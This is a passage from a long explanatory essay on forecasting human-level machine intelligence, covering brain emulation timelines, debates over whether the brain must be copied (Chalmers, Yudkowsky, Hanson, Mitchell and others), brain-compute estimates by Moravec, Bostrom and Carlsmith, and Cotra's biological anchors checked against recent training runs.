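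The 2064 date excludes the fifth of scenarios in which computers never became powerful enough. If those count as failures, the date by which half of all scenarios succeed moves to around 2070. Sandberg also assumed that the neuroscience problem can be solved. He did not estimate the chance that it can't, so all the probabilities would be lower for a reader who doubts this assumption.

The median also depends heavily on how computing power grows. In the main version, growth eventually levels off. With an older set of data on computer performance, the median moves slightly earlier, to 2059, but 51 per cent of scenarios never succeed, so there is no year by which half of all scenarios have succeeded. With a simple exponential curve that never levels off, the median moves half a century later, to 2115. The exponential gives a later date because it follows the slower average growth of many decades,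 while the curve with a limit follows the faster growth of recent years until it flattens.

Sandberg wrote that the model in many ways just combines his guesses, and that readers should take its predictions "with a great deal of salt". The model is useful mainly because anyone can replace a guess and see how the predictions change.

Some of the model's guesses need replacing, because it is twelve years old and its main data on computers come from a 2006 paper. Faster microscopes would change the median little, because scanning was rarely the last requirement to be met. Automated tracing should matter more, since Sandberg counted it as part of the neuroscience problem. But that problem also includes working out function from structure, and work on the worm has given researchers reason to expect that to take longer.

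The 2064 median comes from this 2014 working paper and is easy to confuse with the dates in the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap gives hardware dates for each level and a rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. Its hardware dates assume that scanning and neuroscience will be ready in time, while the 2014 model allows either of them to delay emulation.

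Recent opinion is still imprecise. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists believe emulation will happen, probably in a few decades. But according to the summary of expert views in *Futures with Digital Minds*, emulation will not come soon and may never come, although AI could speed it up.

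## Arguments over whether the brain has to be copied

Slow progress on brain emulation delays human-level machine intelligence only if no other route reaches it first. People have argued about this largely by comparing the brain to birds, old software and turbulent water. Their arguments address different claims within the shortcut assumption: (a) researchers can find the principles of intelligence without mapping the brain, (b) most of the brain's processing is dispensable, and (c) a machine built by the shortcut will arrive before a working emulation.

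### Emulation as a proof of possibility

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used brain emulation to argue that machines will reach human-level intelligence at all. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. His argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
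3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using their abilities.

"Before long" means within centuries. The things that might stop people include a disaster or a decision not to build such machines.

Other philosophers had given reasons to reject each premise. Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect copy might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which is how most people would judge whether a machine can do a person's work. He takes more seriously the possibility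 that something non-physical affects the brain, and doesn't regard the matter as settled, though he sees little evidence for it.

Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate the brain needs more support than he gives it. He relies partly on the principle that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. This principle implies that emulation is possible in theory, but simulating individual molecules, near the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, would need an impossibly large computer. Emulation is therefore practical only if a much coarser level of detail is enough.

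Chalmers adds that his argument doesn't show "how AI will first be attained". He mentions artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as other possible methods, and doubts only direct programming. So a person can accept every step of the emulation argument and still expect a shortcut. The argument doesn't settle claims (a), (b) and (c), but it gives people who reject them a reason to think human-level machine intelligence is possible.

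### Aircraft do not flap

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that emulation will not come first. His reasoning is historical:

1. When engineers have reproduced a natural ability that once seemed mysterious, they have first understood how it works, then built something unlike the living original.
2. Intelligence seems no more mysterious now than those abilities did before anyone understood them.
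3. So the first human-level machine will probably come from understanding intelligence, and not from copying a brain.

Cars do not reproduce the biochemistry of horses, nor sonar that of bats. Yudkowsky challenged supporters of emulation to name a technology that people first developed by copying biology at a low level, without understanding why it worked. He said one minor example wouldn't surprise him, but three examples or a single major one would.

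He thinks emulation appeals to people because they can easily picture copying a brain cell by cell, whereas a theory of intelligence is hard to imagine before somebody has it. For the same reason, a mechanical bird would have been easier to imagine in 1890 than an aeroplane. What people can easily imagine depends on what they already know, so it is a poor guide to what they will discover.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is only about the order of events. He doubts that anyone in 1880 could have known when powered flight would arrive, but thinks a sensible person could have guessed that it would come before an exact mechanical copy of a bird. The argument therefore supports claims (a) and (c), but it gives no date for either route and implies nothing about how much of the brain's processing is dispensable.

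A possible answer to his challenge came in 2010, when a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a near-copy of a bacterium's genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell lived and divided under the control of the new genome, although nobody knew what many of its genes did. But this is at most a partial counterexample, because the team needed a living cell to read the genome and so had copied only part of the system.

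The historical record is also a biased sample. It includes only abilities that engineers have managed to reproduce, which tend to be the ones they found easiest to understand. Intelligence could be among the abilities that nobody has yet understood or copied.

Engineers could also build machine intelligence without understanding intelligence or copying the brain. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years without a theory of heredity, and engineers now train neural networks whose inner workings they understand poorly. So even if Yudkowsky is right that emulation won't come first, he could be wrong that understanding will.

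In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used flight to make a narrower point against people who infer that AI must be far away because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He argued that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs whether or not a simple design would also work. A bird's wing is much more intricate than an aeroplane's, but that was no evidence that people would need the same intricacy to fly. If he is right, the complexity of the brain is only weak evidence against claim (a), though his argument doesn't show that the shortcut exists.

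### Where the comparison with flight breaks down

Flight has a simple measure of success. A machine either stays in the air or comes down, and its builders can record how far it went and how much it carried. It also has a compact theory. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × C,

where C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The equation does not mention feathers or flapping. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift, so a fixed wing will do if an engine can push it fast enough. The Wright brothers worked from an early version of this equation and measured the effects of different wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

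Whether intelligence has a comparable measure is disputed. Chalmers notes that many psychologists believe in a single general intelligence, because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Critics doubt that any single property deserves to be called general intelligence. Even if people have such a property, the correlations behind it may not hold in machines. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. Chalmers thinks a forecaster can avoid the problem by considering particular abilities, such as programming, instead of intelligence as a whole. That is reasonable, but it replaces one test with many, and a forecaster learns less from success on any one of them about how much progress is still needed than the Wrights learned from a short hop.

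The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence has a compact theory. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he described it as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. He pointed out that living things and industries improve mostly through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to be similar, although academics like to reduce a subject to a few simple principles. He also thought that researchers with an insect's computing power still couldn't solve all the small, messy problems that insects deal with.

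If Hanson is right, there is no equivalent of the lift equation for researchers to find, and they would have to develop the tools one at a time. Claim (a) could still be true, but the work would be more like building Cyc than inventing the aeroplane.

Hanson said he might change his mind if human brains differed in important ways in architecture from those of other primates. He reads the research as showing that several modest improvements gave people language and culture. But the same finding could support his opponents, because if modest changes to an ape's brain had such large effects, the ape's brain may already have worked on fairly general principles.

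### What evolution had to work with

Another argument for a shortcut starts from the conditions under which the brain evolved:

1. Evolution built the brain under limits that engineers do not share.
2. Some features of the brain probably exist only because of those limits.
3. So engineers can leave those features out and still match a person.

The human brain evolved under limits that engineers don't face. It runs on about 20 watts, and its living cells carry signals far more slowly than wires do. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the animals at every intermediate stage of the brain's evolution had to survive and reproduce. An engineer can use a building full of processors, plug it into the grid and start again if a design fails.

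Chalmers similarly argues that people can build AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and deliberate design should be faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Its success on Earth doesn't rule this out, because people could only find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded.

A tight energy budget is a reason to doubt claim (b), although people sometimes use these limits to support it. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy. In animals that often went hungry, natural selection would have tended to remove processing that used energy but achieved nothing. On this reasoning, the brain should contain less waste than a system built by engineers with cheap electricity.

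The slowness of neurons also supports claim (b) less than it might seem. Most neurons fire no more than a few hundred times a second, so a brain can get a quick result only by having many cells work at once. Bostrom writes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. One fast component could therefore do the work of many slow ones, which would reduce the number of parts, but the total number of operations could stay the same.

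The argument best supports a different claim, that engineers can succeed with inefficient designs. Aircraft did not have to be as efficient as birds, because engines could burn large amounts of fuel. Similarly, a computing centre that draws 20 megawatts uses as much power as a million brains, so its programs could work with much cruder methods. This supports claims (a) and (c) even if (b) is false. Moravec's comparison of the retina with computer vision programs tests (b) more directly, because it estimates how much computation is needed to replace a piece of nervous tissue.

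### Hanson's case for porting the brain

Hanson is also the best-known defender of the view that emulation will come first. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, he compared emulation to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer could watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new program that does the same. Or, without understanding the program, the programmer could write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, then run the original program on it.

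Applied to the brain, his argument is:

1. A human mind is like a program that runs on the brain.
2. An emulator can run a program that nobody understands.
3. An emulator for the brain requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals.
4. All three will probably be good enough "within roughly a century".
5. So people will probably be able to run human minds on computers without first finding a theory of intelligence.

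The comparison with an old computer is helpful, but people designed that computer, and its manual lists what each instruction does. Researchers have no such manual for the brain, so they must discover both what its parts do and which details they can ignore. They have not yet managed this even for the roundworm.

Hanson might answer that engineers don't need to understand an organ fully to replace its function. He points out that they already have working substitutes for some systems that exchange signals with the brain, such as parts of the ear and hand. These devices are encouraging, but they sit at the edge of the brain and rely on it to adapt to them, while an emulation would have to replace the part that adapts.

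The argument so far shows only that emulation could work, which is compatible with every part of the shortcut assumption. Hanson needs a further argument to show that emulation will beat the alternatives, and he bases it on cost. He observes that bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all accumulated a great many small adjustments to their surroundings. The more of these a system contains, the less sense it makes to replace it with a new design. He regards the human mind as one of the most intricate systems of this kind. The world economy has also adapted to human minds, so a machine that inherited their detail would have a large competitive advantage over one that had to reinvent it.

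This is an argument against claim (c), and it makes claim (a) less useful even if true, because the principles of intelligence would be only a small part of what a machine needs. Cyc's slow progress fits this argument well. But Hanson is comparing emulation with building a substitute from scratch, and a machine might acquire much of the same detail without a brain scan by learning from what people have written, which is roughly what language models do.

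### Hanson's dates and bets

Hanson expects human-level AI much later than most people who discuss it. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He has seen repeated booms in which impressive demonstrations persuaded people that success was near. He also thinks progress usually comes in many small steps, so he considers a sudden leap to human level unlikely.

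In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson later gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI of any kind, including emulations. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" to get there first than AI based on language models, so his preference for emulation is weaker than his reputation suggests, at least in that comparison. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, as of 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means much the same as human-level machine intelligence.

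He has bet money on the outcome. His wager with Joshua Fox has these terms:

- **Stake:** The loser pays whatever $3,000, invested in a broad American share fund on the day of the bet, has become worth. The odds are even.
- **Date:** The bet ends when human-level or better machines routinely control more computing power than ordinary people do, with human brains included in the count.
- **Winner:** Hanson wins if AI closely based on brain emulations controls more of the machines' share at that point. Otherwise Fox wins.
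- **Unclear cases:** If the leading machines are hard to classify, the two men will ask whether they are closer to a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals at the time of the bet.
- **Cancellation:** The bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense.

These terms do not quite test claim (c), because they concern which kind of machine dominates rather than which comes first. If a shortcut produced the first human-level machine but emulations overtook it before machines controlled most computing power, claim (c) would be true and Hanson would still win the bet.

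A second bet, with Matthew Barnett, is closer to claim (c). It is about whether emulations, which Hanson calls "ems", will come before "de novo AGI", meaning general AI built without copying a brain. Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and the 71 who answered collectively gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning. The forecasters were a small group of volunteers giving opinions about future research, not evidence about brains. Still, Hanson's near-even guess and their 3 per cent are too far apart for both to be good estimates.

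### Is emulation mathematically impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith agree with Hanson about the importance of copying the brain, but conclude that nobody will ever build human-level machine intelligence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In slightly shortened form, it is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
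2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in that way.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, for systems whose behaviour depends on more than their last step or two and for which averaging over space and time loses information. They count turbulence among the simplest examples. They also argue that approximations of such systems will fail because the errors grow exponentially.

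Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, rejects Landgrebe and Smith's premise that emulation is the only way to reach human-level machine intelligence. The premise amounts to denying claim (a), and he finds that they haven't justified it. He distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system does by any method, from emulation, which also reproduces how the system does it. He thinks most AI researchers need only simulation. People also vary in intelligence, so a machine doesn't have to match anyone exactly, only fall somewhere within the human range.

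Rapaport then questions what Landgrebe and Smith mean by "impossible". Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The proof covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in this strict sense, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. They show at most that no known mathematics can model a complex system in the way they require. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out a large enough revolution. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have dismissed the mathematics of modern physics just as confidently.

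Finally, he argues that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if it causes some. People also rely on incomplete models of a complicated world, and have to ignore most of what is going on to act at all.

The growth of errors is a smaller problem for emulation than Landgrebe and Smith suppose. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that even an excellent emulation would soon behave differently from the original. But an emulation needs only to behave realistically, just as a weather model can produce a realistic spring in Leeds without predicting whether it will rain there on a particular day next spring. Small errors could still accumulate until the copy had seizures or stopped forming memories, which is a good reason to test emulations carefully but doesn't make them impossible.

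Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport notes that ChatGPT arguably already responds this way.

### Intelligence outside the brain

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, identifies a mistake that she thinks symbolic AI, neural networks and brain uploading have in common, which is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Her objection has roughly this form:

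1. Human thought depends on the body, the emotions and social life as well as the brain.
2. Most AI research, and the idea of uploading a brain, treats the body as little more than a source of inputs and an outlet for behaviour.
3. So these approaches may leave out something that human-level intelligence requires.

Mitchell cites research suggesting that the brain structures involved in thinking are richly connected to those that control sensation and movement. Studies of language suggest that people understand many abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they talk about grasping a point. She doubts that pure reason can be separated from emotion and culture, though she presents this as an open question.

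Mitchell's objection directly challenges Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which implies that a symbol system could be generally intelligent without a body. Supporters of emulation already plan to give the copy a simulated body and surroundings, but if Mitchell is right, a crude body might not be enough. If thought depends heavily on hormones or on the state of the gut, engineers would have to model those too.

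Mitchell also criticises Simon's remark that everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. If Simon were right, researchers could ignore fast, unconscious processes and study only deliberate thought. Mitchell replies that people underestimate those processes because they are unaware of them. Claim (b) requires so much of the brain's work to be dispensable, and Mitchell's reply is a good reason to doubt that it is.

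Her evidence is weaker against claim (a) because it comes from human beings. It may show how people think, but not that every intelligent machine must think the same way. Haugeland's two questions about symbolic AI rested on the same distinction. Language models, which learn chiefly from text, have since done a good deal of intellectual work without bodies. To make progress, Mitchell suggests studying how young children develop common sense. That would not require mapping any brains, so her objection to current methods is compatible with claim (a).

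### More certain, but perhaps slower

Bostrom thought that biology-inspired approaches are more certain to succeed but may not succeed first, a view that combines parts of both sides. Suppose emulation has a 90 per cent chance of working eventually but will take a century, while a shortcut has a 60 per cent chance of working and would take 40 years. Emulation is the safer choice for someone who can wait, but the shortcut is more likely to come first. These figures are only illustrative, and Bostrom did not claim to know the real ones. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that several paths should eventually lead to human-level machine intelligence, and that nobody knows which will get there first.

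Work on brain emulation might lead to another kind of AI before it produces an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* argues that researchers who model the brain's components will learn things that help them design AI. They could then build neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's working principles, before they knew every detail needed for an exact copy.

This is plausible, but it assumes that understanding the components will reveal the principles. Hanson's central argument is that an emulator can work without anyone understanding the program it runs, and a detailed model of a brain might be as hard to interpret as the brain. Researchers could at least experiment more freely on the model, changing one connection at a time and rerunning it. If they found the principles that way, claim (c) would hold because brain-like AI had arrived before a complete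 emulation, but claim (a) would fail because they had needed to study the brain in detail to build it.

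## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

Some forecasters expect human-level machine intelligence when computers become as powerful as a brain. They think nobody has to map the brain first, but they largely reject the claim that most of its processing is dispensable, so they don't expect to succeed on a much weaker machine. Their view is a compromise between that of the early symbolic researchers, who thought they had nearly enough hardware, and that of the supporters of emulation, whose approach requires a brain scan as well as a computer.

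Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, reached this position by trying to make computers see. In the early 1970s he worked on stereoscopic vision under John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that their mainframe could not do even this basic task in real time, so the work of a whole nervous system had to be much further out of reach.

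In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that faster computers had brought better AI programs, which is what should happen if hardware was holding AI back. A program could follow a white line at a million instructions per second, complicated grey patches at ten million, and a road at a hundred million. AI researchers had been stuck at about a million for decades because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. The improvement is good evidence that hardware limited computer vision, but weaker evidence that it limited reasoning, which may need much less computation.

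### Counting signals and scaling up the retina

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by counting the signals that pass between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17.

Bostrom counted each bit as one operation and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the brain's background noise, so a program might not need to represent each neuron.

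Moravec started from the work that a piece of nervous tissue does. The retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, sends the brain about a million reports of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes

10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, and multiplying by that figure gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

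This works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec acknowledged was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. So he kept a modest version of claim (b), in which engineers can skip the details of individual neurons but still have to replace the work of the whole brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He put Deep Blue's specialised chips at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and the same reasoning applied to Deep Junior, which ran at 1.5 × 10^10 instructions per second, would give a fraction of less than a six-thousandth. The result depends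 on how good the chess program is, so it gives little support to any particular figure for the brain.

### What a factor of a thousand costs

Bostrom's rounded estimate is a thousand times Moravec's, but a thousand is only about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). The delay is therefore

log₂(1,000) × doubling time ≈ 10 × doubling time.

The higher estimate postpones the date by ten years if computing power doubles every 12 months, and by fifteen years if it doubles every 18 months.

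The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. From there, Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and his own between 2015 and 2024. Because the trend is exponential, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the forecast by only a decade or so. If the trend slowed to a doubling time of two and a half years, the same error would shift the forecast by 25 years.

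These dates are only for hardware. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain's principles by about 2012. He was encouraged by evidence that the cortex is flexible. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region developed responses to visual features. If most of the cortex starts out much the same, researchers might need to find only a few learning rules and a suitable starting structure, and could leave the rest to experience.

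Bostrom therefore expected AI research to draw on neuroscience, but not on a map of any particular person's brain. He doubted that backpropagation, a standard method for training artificial neural networks, would work well on large ones. Progress later came partly from this method, which engineers used to train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. His title also suggests more than he believed. In 2008 he added that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, had less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033.

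Moravec revised his own estimates several times:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec's first estimate compared switching in brains and circuits. His second scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, and his third scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. His forecast date changed mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for an enormous machine. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost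 less than people.

### How much is enough

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise this kind of forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used a figure of 10^16 calculations per second for the brain, which is between Moravec's and Bostrom's figures, and predicted human-level AI by 2029.

The most thorough study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. It gives a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, with the right software, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

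Carlsmith's main method resembles Bostrom's. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thought neurons most plausibly fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives his full range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom had assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse, at least a hundred times as many. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 is ten million times lower than the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for an emulation that tracks the electrical state of each small part of a neuron. His figure is lower because he wanted to match only what the brain can do.

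The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each arithmetic operation corresponds to at least one erasure, a machine should need no more than that many operations per second to match a brain. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but he thought the real requirement was unlikely to be higher.

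The retina is one of the best-understood pieces of nervous tissue, but it turned out to be a less reliable starting point than Moravec had supposed. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith points out that the retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected is missing. Recent neural network models of its output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though these models may use more computation than necessary and Carlsmith was very unsure of the numbers.

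Carlsmith compares his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a brain-based estimate can show that an amount of computing power is sufficient without showing that it is necessary. Moravec's and Bostrom's figures are therefore compatible with claim (b), although their forecasts assume that nobody will make much use of it.

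### From running a mind to training one

In deep learning, producing a program takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer powerful enough to run a human-level program could therefore be much too weak to create one.

Moravec suggested that factories might train robot programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the computers in the robots, then copy the results into each robot. But he based his forecast date on the power of the computer that would run the finished program.

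*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra, estimates when a project could first afford to train a "transformative" model. Cotra defined such a model by its effects, as one whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, so it is not quite the same as human-level machine intelligence. The research organisation Epoch AI published a summary of the report in 2022.

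Cotra used several facts about biology as starting points, or anchors, for the amount of training computation:

| Anchor | What the training resembles | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Learning from tasks that last seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Learning from tasks that last hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
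| Neural network, long horizon | Learning from tasks that last weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15–20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The table has two ranges because Epoch AI's summary gives 15 per cent to short horizons and 20 to long ones, while a later table by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn reverses these figures. The three neural network anchors total 65 per cent in both sources.

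The lifetime anchor starts with Carlsmith's central estimate and a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra did not think engineers could match this. Existing networks needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Manufactured objects also tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, which gave 10^27. She then reduced the probability of the lowest values, because they implied that a company could already have trained a transformative model, and none had. This raised the median to about 10^28.

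Her evolution anchor treats evolution as a search that happened to find the human brain. She assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each did, on average, as much computation as a nematode worm. A reasonable round figure for the time since the first neurons is 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Over that time, a total of 10^41 FLOP corresponds to roughly 10,000 operations per second for each animal.

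The neural network anchors, which matter most, assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain. The amount of training it needs depends on how long it takes to measure whether a change has improved the model. That takes almost no time if the model predicts the next word in a sentence, but might take months if it plans a company's strategy. Nobody knew how long this horizon needed to be. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10^9 seconds, and called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

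Cotra then estimated when someone could pay for the training. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on training would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output. Combining these trends with the anchors gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

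### Does the brain set the price?

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Machines with different designs use energy differently, so nobody would conclude from the brain's 20 watts that human-level AI must use the same amount of power, or that it should have arrived as soon as computers could draw that much. He argued that they also use computation differently, so a forecaster can learn little about how much a machine will need from how much the brain uses.

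According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky also thought that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones before then. Yudkowsky reluctantly offered a biological comparison of his own. Alexander's earlier essay *Bio Anchors* reports him as saying that Moravec went wrong by ignoring training, and that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. But that range, from 10^24 to 10^41, spans 17 orders of magnitude, which is too wide to produce a useful date.

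Cotra's defenders reply that her method doesn't require AI to resemble a brain. Epoch AI explains that training a single huge model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if somebody finds a more efficient design. Cotra thought the model gave too little probability to later success, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then, and too much to early success, because of obstacles such as regulation.

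This is a good reply to the energy comparison, provided that brute force would work with enough computation. But if the calculation gives a late limit, 2050 is too late to be a best estimate, and the anchors don't show how much earlier the best estimate should be.

Other critics thought the lifetime anchor deserved more attention. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes considered what would follow if the brain learns by an algorithm quite unlike deep learning and researchers eventually come to understand it. Cotra had argued that the anchor was less plausible because no company had succeeded with that much computation, but Byrnes answered that companies cannot run an algorithm nobody has discovered.

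Byrnes also objected to the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer, so Byrnes thought a further penalty for human engineering counted the same inefficiency twice. He expected a mature version of the brain's algorithm to need less computation than a simulation of the neurons that run it. For example, thirty neurons might produce a steady rhythm that a programmer could reproduce with a single line of code. On these assumptions, he gave at least a 25 per cent chance that training would cost less than $10 million.

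Byrnes restored claim (b) to a method that had mostly left it out. His argument is sound if the algorithm exists and people can understand it, but he gave no evidence for those assumptions and did not fully believe them himself. The low price also doesn't mean the date is early, because the forecast then depends on when somebody has the necessary insight.

### After the thresholds

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, exceeding Moravec's figure within the period Bostrom had given. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than Bostrom's estimate for the brain and again within his dates. In the same year, a processor costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s.

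Neither supercomputer led to human-level machine intelligence. This refutes any forecast that treated hardware as sufficient, though Bostrom and Moravec had both said that software would be needed too. It doesn't show that their estimates of the brain's computing power were too low, because a computer can be powerful enough to run a human-level program even if nobody has written one.

Developers have also trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime. According to Epoch AI, Google's PaLM language model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In June 2025 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, or about 20 and 460 human lifetimes of computation on Carlsmith's central estimate. Neither GPT-4 nor Grok-3 could do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do.

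The result counts against the idea that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough for whatever learning method is available, but it provides little evidence about Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm. The number of lifetimes is also very uncertain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime is 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4 used only a fifth of a lifetime and Grok-3 between four and five.

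Grok-3 also did not clearly pass Cotra's own lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP, which was more than twenty times the computation used to train it. Her figure assumed the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to allow for later improvements. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after four and a half years Grok-3's training was equivalent to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods, well over the anchor. If efficiency only doubled every two and a half years, the equivalent is about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, well under it.

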